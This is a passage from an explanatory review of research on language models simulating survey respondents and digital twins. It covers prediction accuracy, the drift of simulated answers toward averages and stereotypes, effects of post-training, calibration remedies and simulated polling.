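Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.346, so it avoided about a third of the baseline's errors. The two figures imply that the baseline was right only about 57% of the time, which seems low for a list that includes popular policies such as background checks on gun buyers. The baseline may use one majority answer for all 30 policies. If so, the models would have a smaller advantage over a baseline that predicted each policy's own majority answer.

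Models were more accurate when they reported high confidence, but some reported it almost always. Exaone 3.5 32B, an open model from LG, reported high confidence in about 40% of its answers, and 81% of those were right. GPT-5 mini reported high confidence in about 89% of its answers, and 72% of those were right, so its confidence was little help in identifying which predictions were correct.

The models predicted a person's overall politics considerably better than their views on single policies. Shor and colleagues used all 30 answers to place each real and simulated respondent on a single, roughly left-to-right scale. The real and simulated positions correlated at 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the model. For single policies, the highest correlation was 0.43, and because that figure pools all the policies, it partly reflects differences in their popularity.

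#### Inference, memory or stereotype

To find out what the predictions rely on, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts support for each policy from respondents' characteristics, once to the real answers and once to the simulated ones. Party was a much stronger predictor in the simulated answers on all the issues they studied. This suggests that the language models mostly stereotype people by party, predicting what a typical Democrat or Republican would say and making little accurate use of other facts about the person.

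The draft doesn't rule out that the models drew on memorized survey results. The team chose the 2021 survey partly because it was old enough for every model's training data to cover 2021. A model could have learned from published results how popular each policy was, but not how a particular respondent had answered.

#### Where the predictions break down

Every model in the tables estimated Republicans' support for policies less accurately than Democrats'. GPT-5 mini's typical error was 10.9 percentage points for Democrats and 19.0 for Republicans, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 20.0 and 33.3.

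Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do badly on rarer groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed figures, which come from the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo, are less clear-cut. The average error was 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans, smaller than the 29.5 points for Republicans as a whole. But the simulation correctly predicted the majority side on only 50% of the policies for Black Republicans, against 80% for all Republicans. The average error was also larger for Black Democrats (20.8 points) than for white Democrats (16.5).

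The order of the facts about a person also affected the model's answers, even with identical wording, though it has no bearing on a real person's views. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same information about 200 respondents in 100 random orders, and estimated support for allowing abortion only to save the mother's life ranged from 13% to 32%. That range overstates the usual variation because it compares the two most extreme runs. The standard deviation across runs was between one and four percentage points for all 30 policies.

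### Personality

Interviews and surveys ask people directly about themselves, but a company might want to build a digital twin from text people wrote without meaning to describe themselves. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, by Di Cursi and colleagues, tests this on 125 Facebook users who had also taken a personality test. Each had written at least 25 posts, and a user's posts totaled 867 words on average.

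GPT-4 and three small open models each read a user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The questionnaire has 12 items for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers averaged the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared these with the user's real scores. All four models are well behind current systems, and the researchers acknowledge that newer ones may do better.

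The main comparison was with scores drawn at random from over 130,000 people who had taken a similar test online. On openness, GPT-4's predictions were off by 0.50 on average and the random draws by 0.68. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4's predictions reflected knowledge of each person, because a random draw is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, the average error of a random draw is about 1.4 times that of predicting the average score for everyone. Predicting the average for openness should therefore be off by roughly 0.48, about the same as GPT-4.

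The other comparison was with the same models answering without any posts. Two of the small models then had an error of only 0.47 on openness, lower than GPT-4's error after reading the users' posts. Reading the posts reduced GPT-4's error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60, but for most combinations of model and trait, the gain was small or absent.

#### People at the extremes

An average error can hide large mistakes about unusual people, so Di Cursi and colleagues measured error separately for the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of users. On openness, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that rates nearly everyone as open would produce this pattern, especially in a sample whose median score is 4.25 out of 5.

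Other models and traits showed the same drift toward typical scores at one or both ends of the range. The researchers then gave the models the person's true trait scores, so they no longer had to interpret posts, and asked them to answer the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 did this well across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism, but less consistently for the other traits. The small models mostly still failed at one end or the other. So part of the problem was that models had trouble acting on a description of a personality even when they were given one.

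#### Why more posts did not help

More text did not consistently make GPT-4 more accurate. As the team gave it growing portions of the six longest sets of posts, its error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often stayed flat. The small models' errors fluctuated more, and one model stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words.

The most likely reason is that another post often adds no evidence about the trait. Someone's tenth complaint about exams doesn't show whether they are generous, and posts from one bad week can make a cheerful person look neurotic. Six people are too few to settle this, and the result applies only to casual posts. For example, the interview simulations by Park and colleagues did distinguish people on the same five traits.

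### A thinker's voice

Few people leave as much evidence of their opinions as professional philosophers. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model, which became known as DigiDan, the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. Participants then saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

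The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his real answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. An expert who recognized the real answer to 39% of the questions and guessed at the rest would score 51%. For two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a real human philosopher, did little better than chance.

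The test shows that a fine-tuned model could write answers that specialists found plausible as Dennett's, but not that those answers stated his opinions. It measured whether readers could pick out the real answer, not whether the four machine answers agreed with it. An expert might choose a machine answer because its vocabulary and style of argument were right, even if it defended a position Dennett would have rejected on that question.

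Simulations can also reproduce a person's views but not their way of speaking. Wang and colleagues had simulated survey respondents debate whether their country should accept newcomers, and other models scored the transcripts. The simulations scored 92 for agreement with the person's survey answers but only 50 for speaking style. The style score measures only how well the language fits the person's demographic group, because the survey has no record of how anyone talks. Success at reproducing a person's views is therefore weak evidence that a simulation reproduces their way of speaking, and vice versa.

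### Which answers follow from the rest

The IndieValueCatalog results show most clearly how well a person's known answers predict their other answers, because they cover 13 subjects with the same people and method. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting the direction of answers for ten of these subjects.

| Subject of the hidden questions | No information about the person | 200 of the person's statements |
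|---|---|---|
| Religion | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Trust and social ties | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Political interest and participation | 36.6% | 51.8% |
| Ethical norms | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Science and technology | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| Political systems | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Priorities for the country | 34.7% | 30.0% |

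Personal statements help most where one answer constrains others. Someone who believes in God and prays daily probably also believes in life after death. Part of the gain on religion may come from correcting GPT-4o's defaults, which were wrong for most respondents, but the statements clearly gave it useful information. Trust and ethical norms work in a similar way.

Happiness was easy to predict for a different reason. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time with no information about the person, and adding the statements did not improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise found higher accuracy on questions where most people in a country agree. Such answers are predictable but not informative about any individual.

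Giving GPT-4o 200 of a person's other answers did not improve its predictions of that person's economic values and priorities for the country. These questions often ask people to weigh one good thing against another, and two people who agree on religion and family can easily choose differently. But the table shows only how much those answers helped GPT-4o, and a method that also learned from other respondents might find connections that GPT-4o missed.

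In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted how satisfied each of 93,901 survey respondents was with life. The predictions largely preserved the relationship between life satisfaction and social and economic position, but varied much less than the real answers. They roughly matched how satisfied people in a given position tend to be, but missed how far one person departs from others in that position.

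The same dependence on what usually goes together makes simulations least accurate for people with unusual combinations of views, such as a devout woman who supports abortion rights or a Republican who wants stricter gun laws. Each view is common enough on its own, but a simulation that infers one from the other will get it wrong. This fits what Jia and colleagues found in their Dutch panel.

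## Why simulated people drift toward the average and the stereotype

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do, and the differences that remain often follow demographic lines. Simple arithmetic can correct some causes of this pattern, but others require more information about the person being simulated, so it matters which cause is at work in a given simulation.

### Pull toward the default answer

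A language model has a default answer to every question, which it gives when it has no information about the person. Suppose the default is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two people's true answers are 2 and 6. Their fitted profiles point in the right directions, but the model moves only a quarter of the way from its default toward each true answer:

4 + 0.25 × (2 − 4) = 3.5

4 + 0.25 × (6 − 4) = 4.5

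The predictions put the two people in the right order but one point apart instead of the true four, because the personal data get a weight of a quarter.

Statisticians would call the base model a prior here, meaning a belief that someone holds before seeing the evidence. In the simplest textbook case, the ideal weight on the evidence is

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

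The prior variance is large when people's true answers differ a lot, and the noise variance is large when the profile is a poor guide to the answer. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, the weight is 0.25, so a forecaster with a vague profile should stay close to the default. The pull toward the default does harm when the model gives good evidence too little weight or when the default is wrong. For example, with a wrong default of 5, the two predictions would be 4.25 and 5.25, and their average would be 4.75 instead of 4.

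A language model doesn't apply one explicit weight to everybody, and unequal weights can also reverse the order of people's answers. Suppose one person's true answer is 1, but their profile barely touches the topic, so that answer gets a weight of 0.1 and a default answer of 4 gets the other 0.9. Another person's true answer is 3, and it gets a weight of 0.5. The predictions are 3.7 and 3.5, so the person with the lower true answer gets the higher prediction.

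There is good evidence for some drift, although its strength varies. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins in the mega-study were closer to the base model than to the people they simulated, while the interview simulations by Park and colleagues were closer to the person. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), a paper on calibrating digital twins, compares ten ways of building twins from the Twin-2K-500 data. In all ten, the twins' answers to a typical question varied less than the human answers, with a standard deviation 49% to 95% as large. The twins' average answer to a typical question also differed from the human average by 0.17 to 0.54 standard deviations.

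The strength of the pull also depends on the model and on how the person's data are formatted. With the record written as ordinary text, GPT-4.1-mini produced 76% of the human spread and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 95%. With the record in JSON, a structured data format, GPT-4.1-mini produced 63%.

If the only problem were a uniform pull toward the average, the correlation across people would be perfect, as it is in the example with 2 and 6. In the mega-study it was about 0.20, so the twins must also lack or misread information about how people differ from one another.

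### The best guess varies less than the truth

Even a simulation with a perfect default and perfect weights would make people look too uniform if it gave its best guess for each person. Suppose four people answer 2, 4, 4 and 6, and their profiles show only that the first two are thrifty and the other two are not. The best guess for each person is their pair's average, which is 3 for the thrifty pair and 5 for the other. The guesses range only from 3 to 5, while the real answers range from 2 to 6.

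In general, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

variance of answers = variance of best guesses + variance the profiles cannot explain

In the example, this is 2 = 1 + 1. R² is the share that the best guesses account for, here one half. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so

standard deviation of best guesses = √R² × standard deviation of answers

In the example, 1 = 0.71 × 1.41.

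When R² is low, best guesses vary much less than human answers. The best twins in the mega-study had a de-meaned R² of about 4.4%, so best guesses from that much information should have only about √0.044, or 21%, of the human spread. Even if a simulation reached the 61.2% ceiling in Twin-2K-500, its best guesses would have only √0.612, or 78%, of the human spread.

A well-calibrated forecast of individuals should therefore vary somewhat less than the people themselves. But the mega-study twins had about 63% of the human spread, three times what a calibrated forecast with their R² would have. This was too little variation for a realistic population and too much for good guesses about individuals, because most of it did not match the differences between the real people.

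Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities can repair the crowd, but at the expense of the individuals. Take 100 people whom the model cannot tell apart, 70 of whom would answer yes. If the model predicts yes for all of them, it is right about 70 people, but the simulated crowd is unanimous. If it instead says yes with a probability of 70% for each person, the crowd looks right, and the expected number of correct predictions falls to 58:

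100 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 58

The simulated crowd now contains about 30 people who say no, but most of them do not match the real people who say no. Unless the profiles completely determine the answers, one set of answers cannot be both the best guess about each person and a realistic picture of the crowd, so a researcher who needs both has to produce two sets.

Training can make a model more accurate at the expense of the spread of its answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested this by training language models on the World Values Survey with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. A simple reward left both accuracy and spread nearly unchanged. A reward shaped by the distribution of answers raised accuracy by 9.1 percentage points but reduced the spread to 21% of the human value. The paper describes fine-tuned models as approaching, but never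 quite becoming, a predictor that always gives the most common answer.

### Small group differences become large ones

A model that always gives the most likely answer can also turn a modest difference between groups into a stereotype. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the model is given only each person's party. It predicts that every Democrat supports the policy and every Republican opposes it, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support another policy, the model predicts that everyone supports it, and the 20-point gap disappears.

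Real simulations usually include more information than this and some randomness, so the effect is weaker. But the example shows how a single habit could exaggerate some group differences and erase others. Several recent studies found both patterns.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared the answers of three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, on seven subjects that included health, crime and technology. Their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Depending on the subject, the models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

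The models tended to erase differences in people's reports of their own circumstances, such as whether they could access services. On other questions, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The three models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

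The Pew Research Center tested whether surveys of digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the digital-twin surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The study's accuracy chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

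The party example produces both of these errors. Picking the most likely answer exaggerates the difference between groups that lean in opposite directions, and it makes groups that lean the same way unanimous. In both cases, the disagreement within each group disappears. The Pew Research Center, in explaining how it uses AI, also says that studies have found that AI estimates understate how much the public disagrees.

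Pew and Verasight are not neutral parties. Pew polls real people and regards that as essential to measuring opinion, and Verasight sells surveys of real people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors of up to 30 points for small subgroups when the simulations used demographic personas. Estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. About 20% of the real people who disapproved of Donald Trump had a simulated counterpart who approved. Independent work such as Ratto's reaches similar conclusions, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain the results.

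Verasight also asked about limiting local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. The simulation put the wrong side in the lead, exaggerated the support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. If the model favors likely answers, that would explain why it produced so few "don't know" answers, because "don't know" is rarely the most likely answer for any type of person, even when many people of every type choose it.

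Digital twins lean on demographics even when the profile contains much more, which a rule about likely answers can't fully explain. The mega-study twins were closer to simulations given only 14 demographic facts than to the people they were meant to copy. In the policy views that Shor and colleagues studied, party predicted the simulated views more strongly than the real ones. Demographic labels are short and common in the text that models learn from. A label such as "Republican" has thousands of associations, while an answer about how someone handles a restaurant bill has very few.

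### Other people's descriptions

The associations a model attaches to a label may also come from people the label doesn't describe. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, point out that online text rarely records who wrote it. A woman who writes about immigration usually doesn't mention that she is a woman. When a text does name a group, the author may well not belong to it. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

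To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then collected 100 answers per group from each of four models and measured whether these were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. The models date from 2023, so the results are dated, but the problem with unlabeled text remains.

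One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions such as immigration, the effect also appeared for women and Generation Z, but much less for White people. It did not appear in ratings of how offensive a comment was, where group membership made little difference to anyone's answer.

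For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said that it could not fully see images of the crowds at the border and relied on sounds and descriptions. A real person with impaired vision would be more likely to talk about immigration than about their eyesight.

The same study argues, less convincingly, that models flatten groups, or lose the variety within them, because training on text rewards the likelier continuation. Suppose 70 of 100 similar texts continue with "yes" and 30 with "no". The usual training error, called cross-entropy, is 0.61 for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and 0.93 for a model that gives it 95%. So training penalizes a model that underestimates the minority answer, though rare opinions can still get lost because a model learns little from a few examples.

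All four models in the study showed flattening, but all four had also been trained further as chat assistants, and that training is a more likely cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson limit their claims to models trained in the usual way on online text and leave open whether models trained in other ways would behave differently.

### Many personas, few kinds of people

Detailed personas ought to prevent stereotyping, since each one combines many attributes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144 fictional personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics, hobbies and appearance. Eight models then filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. The researchers compared the results with the answers that the 2,058 real people in Twin-2K-500 had given to the same questionnaire.

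Each completed questionnaire is a point in a 44-dimensional space, with one dimension per item. The researchers describe the cloud of points with three measures.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. The sphere around each real person is just large enough to include a fixed number of their nearest human neighbors. If 64 of 100 spheres contain at least one simulated person, coverage is 0.64.

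**Clustering** compares the distance from a random location in the space to the nearest simulated person with the distance from a simulated person to their nearest neighbor. The score is the first distance divided by the sum of the two. If random locations are typically 4 units from the nearest simulated person, and simulated people are typically 1 unit from their nearest neighbor, the score is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which means the simulated people sit in clumps with empty space between them. Points scattered at random score about 0.5.

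**Complexity** estimates how many independent ways people vary. If simulated people differed only in how cheerful or gloomy they were, complexity would be about 1.

The researchers also measured fidelity, or how well the questionnaire scores followed the trait levels (low, neutral or high) in the persona. The table's last column gives the gap between the "high" and "low" personas on a trait, in within-group standard deviations.

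| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model resembled the real population on all three measures. Most simulated populations were too clustered, and they varied in at most about half as many directions as real people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had plenty of variety, but nearly all of it lay outside the range of real people. Raising the number of simulated personas from 50 to 1,100 increased coverage and complexity only slowly, and both stayed well below the human values.

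Models that followed their personas more closely did not produce more human-like populations. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 separated "high" from "low" personas by more than six standard deviations. Extraverted personas chose the extraverted end of nearly every item and introverted personas chose the other end, which easily produces a high fidelity score. But ignoring the persona was no better, since the model with the lowest fidelity also had the lowest coverage.

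Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical differences between human groups, which are around 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. That comparison overstates the problem, because those figures are for groups such as men and women, not people chosen for high or low trait scores. If people with bell-shaped scores were split into three equal groups by score, the top and bottom groups would differ by about four standard deviations by the same measure. Gaps of 8 or 14 are still far too large, but gaps of about 4 are not obviously wrong.

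The personas also contribute to the clustering. Describing someone only as "high" in extraversion doesn't distinguish a lively person from an extremely outgoing one, and real people vary more finely than three levels can capture. So some of the clustering comes from coarse descriptions rather than from the model's failure to use them.

The results depended heavily on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on literary characters, gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items, but it used the widest range of answers of any model on 131 moral scenarios. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers to those scenarios. This is evidence against the idea that models always sort people by political ideology, although this task had no human comparison.

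When the models wrote self-introductions, they mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86% on average, but age only 30% and social class 23%. A simulated population built from such texts would look diverse by nationality but have almost no class differences.

The study tested mostly small open models and none of the leading commercial ones. Its personas are fictional, so it can't show whether a twin matches a real person. Within one family of models, though, the larger version exaggerated traits more than the smaller one, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

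### What training as an assistant does

Developers make a chatbot by training a model to predict text, which produces a pretrained model, and then training it further to be a helpful assistant. In this second stage, called post-training, the model usually learns to imitate example answers and is then rewarded for answers that people prefer. An assistant should give reliable, inoffensive answers, so one would expect post-training to narrow the range of opinions the model expresses.

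*The Limits of Simulated Societies* tests this on the World Values Survey. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied 1.22 times as much as human answers, while every post-trained model varied less than humans did. The paper also examines the Tulu models, whose post-training stages are all public. Training them to imitate example answers removed about half of the spread and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Later training on preferences restored a little of the spread. This suggests that the narrowing happens mostly in the imitation stage, before any human ratings are used.

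*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) provides a more controlled test by training models on multiple-choice questions that deliberately count only one perspective as right. Stronger training made a model more likely to give that perspective by default and harder to steer toward others with instructions. The effect appeared with three standard post-training methods and spread to new topics and free-form answers, although the training contained only multiple-choice questions. Commercial post-training is much less one-sided, so the experiments show that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in the models people use.

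The second effect, the loss of steerability, matters more for digital twins. A model with a strong default opinion can still simulate a person well if that person's profile overrides the default. If post-training also makes the default harder to override, the model gives less weight to personal data.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well models predict human behavior before and after post-training. The pretrained version did better in almost every direct comparison, including those with models trained to reason at length. Across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the pretrained versions got better at predicting people, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions grew. The paper argues that more predictable output can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because if post-training only removed randomness, the model's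 most likely answer would stay the same and its accuracy would not fall.

The evidence is mixed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that post-trained models are better at estimating a population's opinions when asked directly, for example for the percentage who would agree, while pretrained models are better suited to producing many varied answers that together resemble the population. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* makes the same point. Post-training seems to preserve much of a model's knowledge about disagreement but make it less able to reproduce that disagreement in its answers.

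The cause of this drift is still uncertain. A pretrained model can continue a text in almost anybody's voice, but post-training concentrates it on a single assistant character, so every simulated person might come out as the assistant playing a role. *Emulate or Estimate?* discusses this explanation but notes a simpler one, in which post-training just makes outputs less random and the assistant character has no special importance.

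Less variety is also sometimes an improvement. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the pretrained and post-trained versions of one Qwen model 200 factual questions, ten times each. The pretrained version gave an average of 9.26 distinct kinds of answer per question, and the post-trained version gave 3.58. A factual question usually has one right answer, so ten different replies suggest confusion rather than a range of views. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also cites a finding that models trained on preferences produce more variety than others when only high-quality outputs are counted. The pretrained Llama model's spread of 1.22 is also too wide, so some of it is probably noise.

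### Matching remedies to causes

Each cause has a remedy, though none of the remedies is complete.

| Cause | Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pull toward the default | Shift and stretch the predictions, using some human answers | Averages and spread | The order of people, if the pull is uneven |
| Facts missing from the profile | Collect answers that bear on the question | Knowledge of the individual | Noise in the person's answers |
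| Best guesses in place of a crowd | Draw answers at random from good probabilities | The variety of the crowd | Individuals, who come out less accurately |
| Always giving the likeliest answer for a group | Ask for the percentage who would choose each option | Exaggerated or vanished group gaps | Wrong beliefs about the group |
| Text written by outsiders | Use names, or text by the people themselves | Part of the misportrayal | Groups that names do not reveal |
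| Narrowing in post-training | Use a pretrained model | Variety | Weak ability to follow a persona |

Calibration, the adjustment in the first row, has to suit the purpose. After removing the item means, the mega-study twins had a correlation of about 0.21 with their humans and 63% of the human spread. To make the simulated crowd as varied as the real one, a researcher would multiply each twin's distance from the average by 1/0.63, or about 1.6. To get the best guess about each person, the researcher would multiply it by 0.21/0.63, or about one third. If the average is 30 and a twin answers 60, the first correction gives 78 and the second gives 40. Both corrections are rough because the spread differs from question to question, but they move the answer in opposite directions.

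Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, is the easiest remedy to try. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 98% and 2% at the standard temperature of 1, these become about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 2. The change is the same for every simulated person with those probabilities, so it adds dissenters without any information about who would dissent. In the *SYN-DIGITS* comparison, setting the temperature to 0.7 raised the spread of GPT-4.1-mini's answers only from 76% to 79% of the human spread. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence that temperature cannot recover the variety that training has removed. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that a higher temperature reduced but did not eliminate flattening in the older models they tested.

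Training models for role-play has worked badly so far. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters cut its coverage of real people from 0.47 to 0.16. A similar step cut Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and a related model that also went through reinforcement learning had 0.38. Fictional characters may be poor training data for simulating real people, since novelists make characters more distinct and more consistent than most people are.

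Giving the model more information about a person is the only remedy that can help it capture who differs from whom, but the information has to be relevant. Verasight reports that more information did not reliably improve its simulations. The interviews by Park and colleagues clearly improved results on the General Social Survey but not in the economic games. A longer profile can also add demographic cues that the model relies on too heavily.

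A pretrained model needs a different kind of profile. Pretrained models don't reliably follow an instruction to play someone, so Xiao and colleagues left them out. But these models do continue a text in the voice it began with, and Moon and colleagues relied on this when they used one with their invented life stories. For a real person, the equivalent would be a text in that person's own words, such as an interview transcript, with the survey question at the end. This would also avoid the problem of outsiders' descriptions.

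Where no such text exists, a prompt can use a name instead of a demographic label. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that writers' names appear beside their texts more often than their race does. The models' answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not all the way. The method does nothing for people with impaired vision or non-binary people, two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently, because a name doesn't indicate either trait.

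## When the profile is consulted instead of the person

Even an accurate simulation may be the wrong thing to consult. The person's loss depends on what they would have done if asked. A poll respondent adds one answer to a total, a loan applicant argues for getting the loan, and a patient decides what happens to their own body.

### Polls without respondents

Some uses of simulated answers don't replace real respondents. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US survey researchers, commissioned a task force on AI in surveys. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), describes three uses of simulated answers, with rising levels of risk. Researchers can test a questionnaire on simulated respondents to find confusing wording or a question that leads people to the wrong page. Mistakes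 here do little harm because real people answer the finished survey. Filling in answers that people skipped or estimating opinion in small groups is riskier, especially if the survey reached few members of the group.

The task force considers replacing respondents entirely the riskiest use. It also suspects that models are worst at simulating the populations that cost the most to reach, where replacing respondents would save the most money.

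The task force also wants researchers to stop calling simulated cases "participants" and to reserve words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. *ai polls are fake polls*, an article about companies that sell simulated samples, makes the same complaint more bluntly in its title. The proposed rules would require researchers to disclose what the AI did, how humans checked it and how many humans answered. AAPOR's members had not yet voted on them when the report came out in May 2026.

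The list omits the number of simulated respondents because it is a poor indicator of quality. In a random sample of real people, more respondents mean less error from chance. Simulated respondents share the model's mistakes, so adding more of them does not remove those mistakes. When Verasight raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. For the same reason, the task force says that researchers cannot calculate a margin of error for simulated answers.

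That result comes from Verasight's most ambitious simulated poll, published in June 2026. The company drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to assign each person likely political attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 questions. The results were off by 1.8 points on congressional vote and 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump, close to the error expected from repeating a real poll. But the error reached 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers less accurate, because the simulated people all moved toward the national picture in the news summary. Verasight concludes that such results are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

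### A test on elections that had not happened yet

For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight simulated 1,000 voters for each of 14 competitive Senate races. It fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote so that the model could not draw on memorized results. It measured how far its forecasts missed the gap between the two parties using root-mean-square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight.

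| | Simulated voters | Average of real polls on the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners picked correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The real polls did better, but not by much. Much of the error in both rows is a lean in the same direction across races. If one subtracts each method's average lean, the remaining errors are about 6.0 and 5.1 points:

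√(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1

Nobody could have made that correction before the election, so it doesn't make up for the errors in the forecasts. But it does show that the simulations captured the differences between states almost as well as the polls did. With only 14 races, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The simulated voters also got the direction of most differences between groups right but made the differences too small. They were least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

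Verasight sells human surveys, so it has an interest in this result. Polls of real people can also be inaccurate. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five organizations in six close Senate races and found average errors of 2.1 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than five points underestimated the Democrats. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's, which cover more races and an earlier date.

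### What a hundred real answers can fix

Researchers can combine the two approaches by simulating many people and asking a few. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, test a method that uses the real answers to estimate the simulation's average error and then subtracts it:

estimate = λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

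The estimate is the sum of two averages. The first is λ times the average simulated answer of the people who were simulated but not asked. The second covers the people who were asked, and averages their real answer minus λ times their simulated one. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation. Suppose a company simulates 10,000 customers, who rate a product 62 out of 100 on average. It also asks 100 others, who rate it 50 on average, although the simulation predicted 60 for them. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (50 − 60) = 52. With λ = 0.2, it is 12.4 + (50 − 12) = 50.4. With λ = 0, the simulation plays no part and the estimate is 50.

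Krsteski and colleagues tried this on Americans' daily calorie intake and on two Pew questions about living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimates from their four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% on average. With 100 real answers and the best λ, the error was 2.8% to 5.4%.

The estimates relied mainly on the real answers of the 100 people, since the best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3. The simulations improved the estimates as much as one to seven extra respondents would have on average, and 14 in the best case. All the models dated from 2024, and better predictions would justify a larger λ. But the method can only be as useful as the simulation is informative. On a Twin-2K-500 question about joining a risky vaccine trial, the gain was equivalent to less than two extra respondents.

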